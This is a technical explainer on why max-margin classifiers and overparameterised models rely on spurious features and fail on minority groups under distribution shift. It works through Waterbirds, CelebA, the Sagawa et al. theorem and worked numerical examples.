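# Why max-margin classifiers can fail under distribution shift

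## Margins, separable data and spurious features

A max-margin classifier separates two classes of training examples with a flat boundary placed as far as possible from the nearest example. The support vector machine, a standard method since the 1990s, is designed to find this boundary, and several other training methods produce it without being designed to. Under distribution shift, the data a classifier is used on differ from the data it was trained on. A wide margin protects against small changes to the training examples, but not against a feature that was correlated with the label in training and no longer is. In some settings, maximizing the margin makes the classifier rely on such a feature.

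The usual example, given in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), is a hypothetical collection of photographs in which most cows stand on green pasture and most camels stand in a desert. A neural network can classify nearly all of these correctly by labelling green pictures "cow" and beige pictures "camel", but it will fail on an ordinary cow on a beach. The animal's shape is an invariant feature (some papers write "core feature"), because its relation to the label stays the same wherever the photograph comes from. The background is a spurious feature, because it is associated with the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere.

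An environment is one of several data distributions that differ in how the spurious feature relates to the label. In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, cows stand on grass in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from another. This small difference suggests that the background is spurious, because its link to the label changes between countries while the shape's link does not. Shuffling the two collections together discards this information. The information would also be missing if the background's link to the label were equally strong in both countries, which is why *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) varies the strength of the spurious feature's link across training sets in its text classification experiments.

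Researchers also divide a single training set into groups, one for each combination of label and spurious attribute. In this example, the two majority groups are cows on grass and camels on sand, where the background matches the label. The two minority groups are cows on sand and camels on grass.

### Linear classifiers and their margins

We represent a photograph as a list x of d numbers, and its label as y = +1 for a cow and y = −1 for a camel. A linear classifier has one weight for each number, collected in a vector w, and computes the score w·x = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d. It labels the photograph a cow if the score is positive and a camel if it is negative. The boundary is the set of inputs with score zero, which is a line in two dimensions and a hyperplane in higher dimensions.

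The classifier labels an example correctly when y(w·x) is positive. If this holds for every training example, the classifier separates, or interpolates, the data. Data are linearly separable if some linear classifier separates them. The distance from a correctly classified example to the boundary is y(w·x)/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the Euclidean norm (length) of w. The margin is the smallest of these distances over the training set.

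The largest margin and the smallest norm turn out to be the same thing. Doubling w doubles every score but moves no boundary, so the length of w is free for us to choose. Choose it so that the smallest value of y(w·x) is exactly 1. The margin is then 1/‖w‖, and making it as large as possible means making ‖w‖ as small as possible. The max-margin classifier therefore solves

minimise ‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i.

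Requiring "at least 1" instead of "exactly 1 for the nearest example" gives the same solution, because any w that gave every example more than 1 could be scaled down and still satisfy the constraints.

*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) includes a small dataset that makes this easy to check by hand. The four examples nearest the boundary are (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5) with label +1, and their mirror images (−0.5, −1.5) and (−1.5, −0.5) with label −1. The smallest weight vector that gives all four a score of at least 1 on the correct side is (0.5, 0.5), which has a norm of about 0.71 and a margin of √2 (about 1.41). The vector (2, 0), which ignores the second coordinate, also separates the four points, but it has a norm of 2 and a margin of 0.5.

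A max-margin classifier also depends on the units in which features are measured, because it minimises the norm of its weights. A feature with small values needs a large weight to produce a score of 1, and a large weight increases the norm. In the cow-and-camel problem of *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021), the animal feature is a hundred times smaller than the background feature, so a classifier that uses only the animal feature needs very large weights.

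A model is overparameterised when it has enough parameters, relative to the number of examples, to fit all of them. For a linear classifier with d weights and N examples, requiring w·xᵢ = yᵢ on every example gives N equations in d unknowns. If d is at least N and no example is a linear combination of the others, a solution exists for any labels, even random ones. Rosset, Zhu and Hastie, in *Margin Maximizing Loss Functions*, call separability a mild assumption in very high-dimensional spaces.

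Raw margins are hard to compare in high dimensions because the noise gets longer as dimensions are added. If each of an input's d coordinates has independent noise with standard deviation σ, the noise vector has a typical length of σ√d. In *Malign Overfitting*, Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) divide the margin by this length to get the normalised margin. With σ = 1 and d = 10,000, the typical noise length is 100. A margin of 5, which would be very large in the two-dimensional example above, is then a normalised margin of only 0.05.

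### Why training ends at the largest margin

Logistic regression is a standard way to fit a linear classifier, and its loss is the two-class form of the one most neural networks use. With s = y(w·x), the loss on an example is log(1 + e^(−s)), which falls towards zero as s grows but never reaches it. On separable data, no w minimizes the loss, because doubling any separating w lowers it. Gradient descent, which repeatedly moves w a small step in the direction that lowers the total loss fastest, therefore keeps lengthening w forever.

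Only the direction of w affects the predictions. A separable dataset usually has infinitely many separating directions, and the loss can approach zero along each of them. A training method's preference for some of these solutions over others is called its implicit bias. Soudry and colleagues proved that under gradient descent on the logistic loss, the direction of w converges to that of the max-margin classifier for any linearly separable dataset, any starting point and any sufficiently small fixed step size.

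This happens because, once s is large, an example contributes to the update of w roughly in proportion to e^(−s). Suppose w has length 20, and two examples lie at distances 1 and 1.5 from the boundary. Their scores are 20 and 30, so the nearer one contributes e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as much. The imbalance grows with w, until only the examples nearest the boundary, the support vectors, noticeably affect its direction. That direction thus becomes a sum of support vectors with non-negative coefficients (after flipping the sign of those with label −1), which is the condition that identifies the solution of the smallest-norm problem.

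After t steps, w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t), where ŵ is the max-margin vector and the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets. The growth is logarithmic because the step size shrinks exponentially as the support vectors' scores grow. When w has grown to ŵ log t, each support vector has a score of about log t, so the next step has size about e^(−log t) = 1/t, and steps of size 1/t add up to about log t.

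Training does converge to the max-margin direction, but very slowly. After t steps, the loss shrinks like 1/t, while the gap between the current direction and the max-margin direction typically shrinks only like 1/log t. Going from a thousand steps to a million cuts the loss by a factor of about a thousand and the gap in direction by a factor of about two. Training for any realistic time therefore stops before reaching the max-margin direction. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) showed that a stronger spurious correlation makes convergence slower.

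The slowness is also a reason to keep training after the training error reaches zero. Soudry and colleagues trained an image network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Between passes 400 and 4,000 through the data, the training error fell from 0.07% to zero and the error on held-out images fell from 9.1% to 8.9%, but the loss on the same held-out images rose from 0.77 to 1.18. Growing weights alone can cause such a rise, because they make the network more confident in its remaining mistakes.

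The result depends on the training algorithm. In simulations by the same authors, momentum and random mini-batches did not change the limit, but Adam, a popular method that adapts the step size for each weight separately, did. After two million passes over a version of their two-dimensional dataset with the second coordinate stretched twentyfold, Adam reached a direction that separated the data but was not the max-margin one. The theory is less direct for deep networks. Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position*, summarises an extension to homogeneous networks, whose output is multiplied by a fixed power of *c* when all their weights are multiplied by *c*.

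Training with an explicit penalty also leads to the widest margin. Logistic regression with an L2 penalty minimises the total loss plus λ‖w‖², where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Rosset and colleagues let λ shrink to zero, which makes the best w longer and longer. If two separating directions have margins m₁ > m₂, vectors of the same length t along them have the same penalty, so only their losses differ. For n examples and the exponential loss e^(−s), which behaves like the logistic loss at large scores, the direction with the wider margin has a total loss of at most n·e^(−t·m₁). The other has a loss of at least e^(−t·m₂), from its nearest example alone. The first loss is smaller once t exceeds (log n)/(m₁ − m₂). Since w eventually grows past this length for any difference in margin, the solutions converge to the direction with the widest margin.

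For the four points above, with margins of 1.41 and 0.5, a length of just over 1.5 is enough. But the argument applies only if the penalty shrinks to zero. With a fixed positive λ, the minimiser is generally not the max-margin classifier, and a strong penalty can prevent a model from separating its training data.

### What a margin guarantees

An example can change sides only if it moves at least as far as its distance to the boundary. So if every training example moves by less than the margin, in any direction, the classifier still classifies them all correctly. This guarantee requires no assumption about what causes the movement.

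The margin's guarantee doesn't cover larger moves, and reversing a spurious feature can be a large move. The dataset of Soudry and colleagues has no spurious features, but suppose its first coordinate measured the animal's shape and its second the background, with positive values for cow shapes and for grass. Moving the cow at (1.5, 0.5) onto sand puts it at (1.5, −0.5). This is a distance of 1, less than the margin of 1.41, and the max-margin classifier (0.5, 0.5) still labels it a cow, with a score of +0.5. Moving the cow at (0.5, 1.5) onto sand puts it at (0.5, −1.5), a distance of 3, and the classifier labels it a camel, with a score of −0.5. The classifier (2, 0), which uses only shape, labels both cows correctly on either background, but it wasn't selected because its margin is about a third as wide.

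No animal in that training set stood on the wrong background, so nothing in the data counted against using the background as a feature. Adding a single cow on sand at (1, −1) changes the solution to (1.25, 0.25). The margin drops to about 0.78, the background weight falls from equalling the shape weight to a fifth of it, and the cow that was misclassified before now scores +0.25. Nagarajan and colleagues consider another small example, in which shape is always exactly +1 or −1, the background is +B or −B, and all four combinations occur. The max-margin classifier then puts no weight on the background, however rare the minority examples are.

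In two dimensions, a classifier can fit a cow on sand only by relying more on shape, so a few minority examples should be enough to rule out the background as a shortcut. In larger problems, an overparameterised classifier can still fail because it has thousands of other coordinates, many of them carrying noise peculiar to one photograph. It can use that noise to memorise the cow on sand, with almost no effect on its predictions for other pictures, and go on using the background everywhere else.

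### Good average error, bad worst-group error

Two image datasets recur in research on this problem. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the first, Waterbirds, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The label is waterbird (seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards) or landbird, and the background is water (ocean or lake) or land (forest). In the training set, 95% of the birds of each kind appear on the matching background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land, the smallest group. In the test set, half the birds of each kind are on water and half on land, so that there are enough minority examples to measure accuracy on them. Researchers report average accuracy with each group weighted by its share of the training set.

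The second dataset is CelebA, an existing collection of celebrity portraits. The task is to tell blond hair from dark hair, and the spurious attribute is gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images (under 1%) show blond men. Nobody engineered this correlation, so CelebA is the more natural test of the two, but the groups may also differ in ways other than the one under study.

The standard measure on both datasets is worst-group error, the highest error rate in any group. Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50, a standard image network, the usual way, by minimising the average loss, until it correctly classified at least 99.9% of the training images in every group. Its average test error was 2.7% on Waterbirds and 5.2% on CelebA, but its worst-group error was 40.0% and 58.9%. The network had fitted the minority training examples but still did badly on new examples of the same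 kind.

A rule that recognised water and land perfectly but ignored the bird would score 95% on average and zero in both minority groups. An average of 97.3% is only 2.3 percentage points higher, so average accuracy is a poor way to distinguish such a rule from a good one.

Large networks often fit every training example, errors included, and still predict new examples well on average, which gave people reason to trust them. Researchers call this benign overfitting. Under classical statistics, a model that flexible would be expected to predict new examples badly. High-dimensional geometry explains part of the difference. The noise in one example is nearly perpendicular to any other input (the cosine of the angle between two random directions in d dimensions is typically about 1/√d, so 0.01 for d = 10,000), so a classifier can fit that noise with hardly any effect on its other predictions.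 Another part of the explanation is implicit bias, the tendency of gradient descent to reach particular solutions among the many that fit the data. There was also theoretical support for wide margins. Rosset and colleagues cite bounds on generalisation error that depend on the margin, though they leave open whether the widest margin predicts best.

All of this concerns new examples from the same distribution as the training data. A training method that picks well among separating classifiers for average error can still pick badly for the minority, even where, as with cows and camels, the shape settles the label and a reliable separating classifier ought to exist. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, found that when training gave extra weight to the minority groups, enlarging the model past the point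 of zero training error lowered the average error but raised the worst-group error. The larger model can keep the spurious rule and memorise the individual exceptions, which does no harm to the average error but does not help it classify new minority examples.

Worst-group error covers only the groups in the dataset. Theorists often want a classifier that stays accurate however strong the spurious correlation is and whichever way it points. Wald and colleagues describe each environment by a number θ between −1 and 1. An input with label y is yμ_c + yθμ_s plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate, where μ_c is the invariant direction and μ_s is the spurious direction, perpendicular to μ_c. The spurious feature agrees with the label at θ = 1, carries no information about it at θ = 0, and is reversed at θ = −1. The robust error of a classifier is its highest error rate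 over all θ between −1 and 1.

For a linear classifier the error in environment θ has a closed form. It is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds

(w·μ_c + θ w·μ_s) / (σ‖w‖).

If the invariant part of this fraction is 2 for some classifier, and the spurious part is 1.5 in the training environment θ = 1, the sum there is 3.5 and the error is about 0.02%. At θ = −1 the spurious part changes sign, so the sum is 0.5 and the error is about 31%, which is the robust error. If the spurious part were at least as large as the invariant part, the robust error would be at least one half, no better than guessing. Wald and colleagues proved that in some high-dimensional cases of this model, every learning rule that separates the training data by a fixed positive normalised margin has, with high probability, a robust error of at least one half, even though a classifier with low robust error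 exists and separates the same data.

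## Minority examples fitted through noise features

An obvious remedy for a neglected minority is reweighting, which multiplies the loss on each example by a factor, here one divided by its group's share of the training set, so that all four groups carry equal weight. Blond men make up 0.85% of the CelebA training photographs, so each gets a factor of about 117. In their 2019 paper, Sagawa and colleagues found that training for the worst group worked only with strong regularisation, meaning a large penalty on the weights or an early end to training. In the 2020 paper, Sagawa and colleagues tested whether making a model larger has the same effect as regularising it less.

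### Larger models, worse minorities

The CelebA experiments used ResNet-10s, which are small image networks, at widths from 1 to 96, all trained with reweighting. The narrowest network had a worst-group error of 12.4% in training and 25.6% in testing. As width increased, training error went to zero and average test error fell, but worst-group test error rose above 60%.

The Waterbirds model was simpler. A fixed, pre-trained network turned each picture into a list of numbers, a random matrix turned that list into *m* new features (with negative values set to zero), and logistic regression classified the result. The value of *m* ranged from 1 to 10,000. The lowest worst-group test error, 26.6%, came from a model with 90 features whose worst-group training error was 17.7%. Among models with zero training error, the lowest worst-group test error was 42.4%.

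On both datasets, the large models had the highest test error on the smallest training group, which was blond men in CelebA and waterbirds on land in Waterbirds. They classified every training example in these groups correctly but misclassified many new ones, which Sagawa and colleagues call memorising. The narrowest CelebA network learned patterns that work for about three quarters of the examples in its worst group. A wide network could have done better by using the same patterns and memorising only the remaining photographs. Both solutions have zero training error, so the explanation must be which one training produces.

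In these experiments, memorisation is inferred from low training error and high test error. Later work examined the networks themselves. *FairDropout* (2025) switched off the neurons that mattered most for individual CelebA training examples. Worst-group training accuracy fell less when those examples came from the minority than when they came from other groups. This is expected if the neurons that fit one blond man contribute little to classifying other blond men. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports that perturbing certain parts of a network substantially lowers minority accuracy but barely affects majority accuracy.

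The harm from size appeared only with reweighting. When Sagawa and colleagues repeated the experiments with the ordinary average loss, worst-group error was above 50% on CelebA and around 44% on Waterbirds, whatever the size of the model. Reweighting reduced this error in small models, but large models lost that benefit. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, ran a broader set of unweighted experiments, with three families of image networks and the language model BERT, and found that larger models never did worse on the worst group. With pre-training they sometimes did better. On Waterbirds, for example, a 152-layer ResNet had a worst-group error about 18% lower than an 18-layer one. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) likewise found that size can hurt in certain cases but generally helps with suitable pre-training and balanced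 classes. The 2020 experiments therefore show that a model large enough to fit every training example can lose the benefit of a correction that works on a small one, but they don't show that overparameterisation hurts minority groups in general.

### The same effect in synthetic data

Groups of real photographs may differ in more than the spurious attribute. Photographs of blond men, for instance, might be mislabelled more often. To rule this out, Sagawa and colleagues generated 3,000 examples in which the groups differ only in the label y and the spurious attribute a, both ±1. In 2,700 of them a = y, and in the other 300 a = −y. Each example has 100 invariant coordinates, equal to y plus noise with standard deviation 10, and 100 spurious coordinates, equal to a plus noise with standard deviation 1.

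Averaging 100 coordinates divides the noise by ten. The average of the invariant coordinates is therefore y plus noise with standard deviation 1, and its sign is wrong for about 16% of examples. The average of the spurious coordinates is a plus noise with standard deviation 0.1, so it identifies the spurious attribute practically every time. Only the invariant feature works for all groups, but it is much noisier than the spurious one.

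Reweighted logistic regression trained on random features of these inputs, the same method used for Waterbirds, produced the same pattern. The lowest worst-group test error was 28.5%, from a model too small to fit the training data. Very large models levelled off at about 55%, although their average error was lower. They did very well on new majority examples and badly on new minority ones.

Because the data are synthetic, the experimenters could change one property at a time:

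- When they removed the spurious signal, by centring those 100 coordinates on zero, the best worst-group error came from an overparameterised model.
- When they made the groups equal in size, overparameterised models had a lower worst-group error than every smaller model.
- When they made the spurious coordinates noisier, leaving the invariant ones alone, the harm shrank. Small models beat large ones only if the spurious feature was at least as informative as the invariant one.

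Average test error improved with size under every setting of group balance and spurious noise they tried.

Sagawa and colleagues explain this by the number of examples a model has to memorise. A classifier that relies on the spurious feature gets the majority right and has to memorise the 300 minority examples. One that relies on the invariant feature has to memorise every example whose noise gives it the wrong sign, about 16% of 3,000, or 476. If training favours the solution with less to memorise, it will produce the classifier that relies on the spurious feature. With equal groups, that classifier would have to memorise 1,500 examples, while the invariant one would still have to memorise only 476. Discarding majority examples also shifts the comparison towards the invariant feature. The count is crude, because a classifier can mix the two features and because reaching a given margin takes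 more than getting the sign right. But it correctly predicts the direction in which the simulation results moved when the group sizes changed.

### A linear model with explicit noise features

In a random-feature model the noise is spread through all the inputs, so it is hard to define what it means to memorise an example. The theoretical part of the paper uses a linear classifier whose inputs contain the noise as separate coordinates. Each input has three parts:

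- one invariant feature, equal to y plus Gaussian noise with variance σ_inv²;
- one spurious feature, equal to a plus Gaussian noise with variance σ_spu²;
- N noise features, each with mean zero and variance σ_noise²/N, unrelated to y or a.

Dividing the variance of each noise feature by N keeps the squared length of the noise part close to σ_noise² for any number of noise features. Adding more of them only makes the noise parts of different examples more nearly perpendicular, so N measures the capacity to memorise. In simulations with matching noise levels, this model and the random-feature model had about the same worst-group error once both were large. The small models differ because the linear model can express the invariant rule even with N = 0, whereas a few random features cannot.

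Theorem 1 concerns the max-margin classifier on such data. Suppose that

- the majority makes up at least 1 − 1/2001 of the training set, which means at least 2,000 majority examples for each minority one;
- there are at least 100 minority examples;
- the invariant feature is noisy: σ_inv² ≥ 1;
- the spurious feature is nearly noiseless: σ_spu² ≤ 1/(16 log(100 n_maj)), where n_maj is the number of majority examples;
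- the noise part is not too long: σ_noise² ≤ n_maj/600².

Then, for all sufficiently large N, the max-margin classifier has a worst-group error of at least 2/3 with high probability over the draw of the training data, which is worse than the 1/2 expected from random guessing.

The second half of the theorem covers N = 0, with the same 2,000-to-1 imbalance, σ_inv² = 1 and σ_spu² = 0. As the training set grows without limit, reweighted logistic regression has a worst-group error below 1/4. Its weights approach 2 on the invariant feature and 0 on the spurious one. A classifier with these limiting weights misclassifies about 16% of each group, the lowest error possible using the invariant feature alone.

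The second half of the theorem depends on reweighting. Without it, the best logistic rule for the same two features gives the invariant feature a weight of 2 and the spurious one a weight of log 2000, about 7.6. This rule classifies a minority example correctly only if the invariant feature points the correct way with a value above 3.8. That value has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, so the rule misclassifies about 99.7% of the minority. The first half holds with or without reweighting, because weights do not change which separating classifier has the largest margin. The theorem therefore matches the image experiments. Reweighting prevents the small model from failing on the minority, but no longer does so once there are enough noise features.

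These conditions are extreme. They require at least 100 minority examples, and with 100 they require at least 200,000 majority examples, or 2,000 for each minority example. Waterbirds has about 19 majority pictures for each minority one, and the synthetic study had nine. With 200,000 majority examples, the standard deviation of the spurious feature can be at most 0.061, while that of the invariant feature must be at least 1.

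The theorem does not specify N₀, but its proof requires the cosine between the noise parts of any two training examples to be below about 1/n⁶, where n is the number of examples. With N noise features, this cosine is typically about 1/√N, so N must be around n¹². For 200,100 examples, that is more than 10⁶³ noise features.

Theorem 1 proves that the failure can happen, but these numbers are a poor guide to when it starts. They come from the proof's bounds, and the harm appeared in the simulations at far milder settings. Sharper analyses also require far fewer dimensions. Behnia, Wang and Thrampoulidis (2022) studied a closely related Gaussian model in *On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized*, and their main bound requires a dimension of only a constant times n² log n. They also proved that the worst-group error of one popular loss designed for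 imbalanced data does not vanish when the groups are unequal and the spurious correlation is significant. *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (2022) found that minority accuracy in plain linear regression gets worse with overparameterisation when the signal is strong relative to the noise.

### What memorising costs

The max-margin classifier has the smallest norm of all classifiers that give every example a score of at least 1, so the proof depends on how much norm it takes to memorise an example.

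Let x be the noise part of one training example, with squared length σ_noise². Adding αx to the classifier's noise weights raises the score of that example by ασ_noise². Other examples hardly notice, since their noise parts are nearly perpendicular to x. The squared norm of the weights goes up by α²σ_noise². To raise one score by r, then, α has to be r/σ_noise², and the price is

r²/σ_noise².

Because the noise parts are nearly perpendicular, the prices for different examples simply add up.

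**Relying on the spurious feature.** The proof constructs a classifier with no weight on the invariant feature and a weight of 1.3125 on the spurious one. The spurious feature has so little noise that, with high probability, it stays within 0.2 of its mean on every training example. Every majority example therefore scores at least 0.8 × 1.3125 = 1.05 and needs no memorising. A minority example can score as low as −1.2 × 1.3125 = −1.575, so the noise weights have to add about 2.6 to reach 1. The total squared norm is about

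1.72 + 6.81 n_min/σ_noise²,

where n_min is the number of minority examples. Apart from a constant, the cost grows with the size of the minority only.

A classifier that relies on the invariant feature and gives the spurious feature zero weight must memorise every example whose noise has given the invariant feature the wrong sign, because increasing the invariant weight cannot correct these errors. With σ_inv = 1, this affects about 16% of examples in both the majority and the minority. The squared norm is then at least about 0.127 n/σ_noise², which grows with the size of the whole sample.

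The smallest case the theorem allows has 100 minority and 200,000 majority examples, and the largest permitted σ_noise² is 0.56. In this case, a classifier that relies on the spurious feature needs a squared weight norm of about 1,230, while one that relies on the invariant feature needs at least 45,600, or 37 times as much. Both margins are small, but the spurious classifier's is at least six times as wide.

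This comparison suggests the theorem but does not prove it, because the max-margin classifier can use both features. The full proof has two more steps.

The first step limits how many majority examples the max-margin classifier can memorise. This classifier has the smallest norm of all, so its squared norm can be no larger than that of the spurious classifier above. The proof counts an example as memorised when the noise weights raise its score by more than 0.9, which requires a squared norm of at least 0.81/σ_noise² per example. The bound of 6.81 n_min/σ_noise² therefore allows at most 8.4 n_min memorised majority examples. With 2,000 majority examples per minority example, that is 0.42% of the majority. The limit on σ_noise² makes the constant 1.72 negligible in this calculation. The proof uses a 2,000-to-1 ratio because a milder imbalance would let the classifier memorise a larger share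 of the majority, which would weaken the bound in the next step.

The second step connects this share to the error on new minority examples. Write v for the weight on the invariant feature, s for the weight on the spurious one, and D for the standard deviation of their combined noise, √(v²σ_inv² + s²σ_spu²). Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. On a new minority example the two features contribute v − s on average, so, leaving out some very small constants,

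worst-group error ≥ Φ((s − v)/D).

On a majority example they contribute v + s on average. An example that the classifier has not memorised gets at most 0.9 from its noise part, so the features must supply at least 0.1. The share of the majority for which they fall short, and which the classifier has to memorise, satisfies

memorised share ≥ Φ((0.1 − s − v)/D).

The spurious weight s appears with opposite signs. Raising it reduces the memorising and increases the minority error. Applying the inverse of Φ to both lines and adding them makes s cancel:

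Φ⁻¹(worst-group error) + Φ⁻¹(memorised share) ≥ (0.1 − 2v)/D ≥ −2/σ_inv ≥ −2.

The middle inequality holds because D is at least vσ_inv. By the first step, the memorised share is at most 0.5%, or 0.6% with the small constants added back. Since Φ⁻¹(0.006) is about −2.51, Φ⁻¹(worst-group error) must be at least 0.51, so the worst-group error is at least a little over two thirds.

The argument describes the classifier that training converges to, but not how long training takes to reach it. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) instead gives an explanation based on the course of training, in which memorising brings the training loss to zero too early and learning stops before the model has picked up the more meaningful pattern. The two explanations are compatible, but the theorem supports only the one about norms.

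The explanation also depends on the spurious feature being less noisy than the invariant one, which Sagawa and colleagues point out may not be true in practice. A rule based on the invariant feature might instead be accurate but complicated, and training might pass over it because it needs large weights.

### A worked example with 1,000 points

The following illustrative example is not from the paper. It drops the noise from both features, which makes the max-margin classifier easy to calculate exactly.

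There are 900 majority and 100 minority points. The invariant feature equals the label y. The spurious feature is 5a, which is either +5 or −5, and its sign matches the label on majority points and opposes it on minority points. Each point also has a noise part of squared length 1,800, perpendicular to the noise part of every other point, including new points. Memorising a point therefore adds little to the squared norm of the weights, since raising its score by r adds only r²/1,800.

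Let p be the amount the invariant feature adds to each point's score on the correct side. Let q be the amount the spurious feature adds on majority points and subtracts on minority points. The weight on the invariant feature is then p, and the weight on the spurious feature is only q/5 because that feature is five times as large.

Before any memorising, majority points score p + q and minority points p − q. To bring every score up to 1, the noise weights have to supply 1 − p − q on each majority point and 1 − p + q on each minority point. The squared norm is therefore

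‖w‖² = p² + q²/25 + 900(1 − p − q)²/1,800 + 100(1 − p + q)²/1,800.

At the minimum, the derivatives with respect to p and q are both zero. After clearing fractions, this gives two equations:

14p + 4q = 5

p + 1.34q = 1

The solution is p = 15/82 ≈ 0.183 and q = 25/41 ≈ 0.610. This leaves a positive gap for the noise weights to fill on both majority points (0.207) and minority points (1.427), as assumed.

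The noise in a new point is perpendicular to the noise in every training point, so only the two features affect the new point's score. New majority points score 0.183 + 0.610 = 0.793, and new minority points score 0.183 − 0.610 = −0.427. The classifier therefore gets every new minority point wrong, so its worst-group error is 100% even though its training error is zero.

A good separating classifier does exist. Setting q = 0 leaves

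‖w‖² = p² + 1,000(1 − p)²/1,800,

which is smallest at p = 5/14 ≈ 0.357. This classifier gives every new point, majority or minority, a score of 0.357 on the correct side, so it makes no errors at all. It loses on margin, which is 1/‖w‖. Using the invariant feature and no memorising at all (p = 1) also classifies everything correctly, with a narrower margin still.

| | Max-margin classifier | Best with no spurious weight | Invariant feature only |
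|---|---|---|---|
| From the invariant feature (p) | 0.183 | 0.357 | 1 |
| From the spurious feature (q) | 0.610 | 0 | 0 |
| Squared norm spent on the two features | 0.048 | 0.128 | 1 |
| Squared norm spent memorising the majority | 0.021 | 0.207 | 0 |
| Squared norm spent memorising the minority | 0.113 | 0.023 | 0 |
| Total squared norm | 0.183 | 0.357 | 1 |
| Margin | 2.34 | 1.67 | 1 |
| Score of a new minority point | −0.427 | 0.357 | 1 |

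More than 60% of the max-margin classifier's squared norm comes from fitting 100 minority points. Setting q, the weight on the spurious feature, to zero would remove most of that. But the noise features would then have to make up a larger margin shortfall on each of the 900 majority points, which would increase the squared norm overall. With 500 points in each group, the formula for ‖w‖² would be the same for q as for −q, so the best q would be zero and the failure would disappear. The failure also disappears if the spurious feature is ±1 instead of ±5, because then p = 0.3 and q = 0.2, and new minority points score p − q = +0.1.

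None of this follows from Theorem 1, because the example breaks several of its conditions. The imbalance is 9 to 1 instead of 2,000 to 1. The invariant feature has no noise, but the theorem requires a variance of at least 1. The squared length of the noise parts is 1,800, but the theorem would allow at most 0.0025 for a majority of 900.

This last difference arises because the classifier memorises for different reasons in the two cases. In the theorem, a noisy invariant feature makes some memorising unavoidable, and when each memorised example adds a lot to the weight norm, the max-margin criterion favours the rule that memorises least. In the example, the invariant feature already separates the data, and the max-margin classifier memorises only because doing so takes a smaller weight norm than putting full weight on that feature. Shorter noise parts increase the norm needed to memorise each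 example. Repeating the calculation with other lengths shows that once the squared length drops below about 474, p exceeds q and the max-margin classifier gets new minority points right.

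## Failure when the invariant feature predicts the label perfectly

The failure in the 1,000-point example depended on noise features and a large spurious feature, even though the invariant feature predicted every label. Nagarajan and colleagues studied what could still go wrong in tasks made as easy as possible. They found one cause of failure that affects the max-margin classifier itself and another that affects gradient descent when it stops after a finite time.

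### The four-point puzzle

The puzzle starts from the small example mentioned earlier, with shape ±1, background ±B and only four distinct points, one for each group. Let the background match the label with probability p. The max-margin classifier ignores the background for every p below 1. To see why, write q for the spurious feature's contribution to the score, as in the 1,000-point example, and a for the invariant feature's. The constraints for majority and minority points are

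a + q ≥ 1 and a − q ≥ 1.

Together these require a ≥ 1 + |q|. Any use of the spurious feature therefore requires a larger invariant weight as well as a nonzero spurious weight, so the norm is smallest when a = 1 and q = 0.

The max-margin classifier doesn't fail on these four points, even though they seem to capture everything that matters about the cow-and-camel problem. It does fail on a slightly more realistic task. Nagarajan and colleagues divided MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, into two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. They turned each image into 50,000 random features, enough to make the data linearly separable, and added one spurious coordinate equal to +100 or −100, about a tenth of the length of the rest of the input. In the test data, this coordinate always had the wrong sign. The classifier's test accuracy fell steadily as the correlation between the coordinate and the label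 in training rose from none (p = 0.5) to perfect (p = 1). A version with two classes from CIFAR-10 gave similar results.

### Five constraints that exclude easier explanations

A spurious feature can mislead a classifier for many reasons. To exclude the more obvious ones, Nagarajan and colleagues defined "easy-to-learn" tasks by five constraints:

1. The invariant features determine the label in every environment. Without this, a classifier might need the spurious feature for information that a noisy invariant feature lacks, as in the theorem of Sagawa and colleagues.
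2. The invariant features have the same distribution in every environment. Without this, the test examples could simply be harder. Suppose the true boundary is at −0.5 and the training values are ±2 and ±3. The max-margin boundary is then at 0, and a positive test example at −0.4 falls on the wrong side.
3. Among examples with the same label, the spurious feature is independent of the invariant ones. Without this, the two could fit together in a way that widens the margin. If they always add up to +1 for one class and −1 for the other, the max-margin classifier weights them equally.
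4. In training, the spurious feature is a single number with two possible values, +B and −B. Without this, many weak spurious features could add up to a strong one. In an MNIST variant, each pixel of an extra image channel matched the label with a probability of 55% or 60%, depending on the environment. A network's accuracy dropped to zero when every such pixel was reversed.
5. The invariant and spurious features have separate coordinates. Without this, using one could mean using the other. Suppose the invariant feature is ±1, the spurious one is ±0.5, and the two coordinates are the invariant feature and the sum of both. Each coordinate then always has the label's sign, so the max-margin classifier uses both, with weights of 0.8 and 0.4, and the second weight brings in the spurious feature.

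The four-point task and the digit task both satisfy all five constraints, so none of these explanations accounts for the difference between them.

### Geometric skew

The four points lack variation in the invariant feature. Every cow has a shape value of exactly 1. In real data, some animals are harder to recognise than others, and a large group is likely to contain harder examples than a small one.

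The following example is not from the paper. Suppose most animals have a shape value of ±1, but a few are partly hidden and have a value of only ±0.1. The background value is ±1. The training set contains partly hidden cows on grass and partly hidden camels on sand, but the minority is so small that it includes no partly hidden animals.

A classifier that uses only shape needs a weight of 10 to give the hidden animals a score of 1, so its margin is 0.1. The max-margin classifier has to satisfy 0.1a + q ≥ 1 for hidden majority animals and a − q ≥ 1 for ordinary minority animals. The solution with the smallest norm is a = 1.82 and q = 0.82. Its norm is 1.99, so its margin is 0.50, five times that of the shape-only classifier. It still classifies ordinary cows on sand correctly, but it gives a hidden cow on sand a score of 0.18 − 0.82 = −0.64 and labels it a camel.

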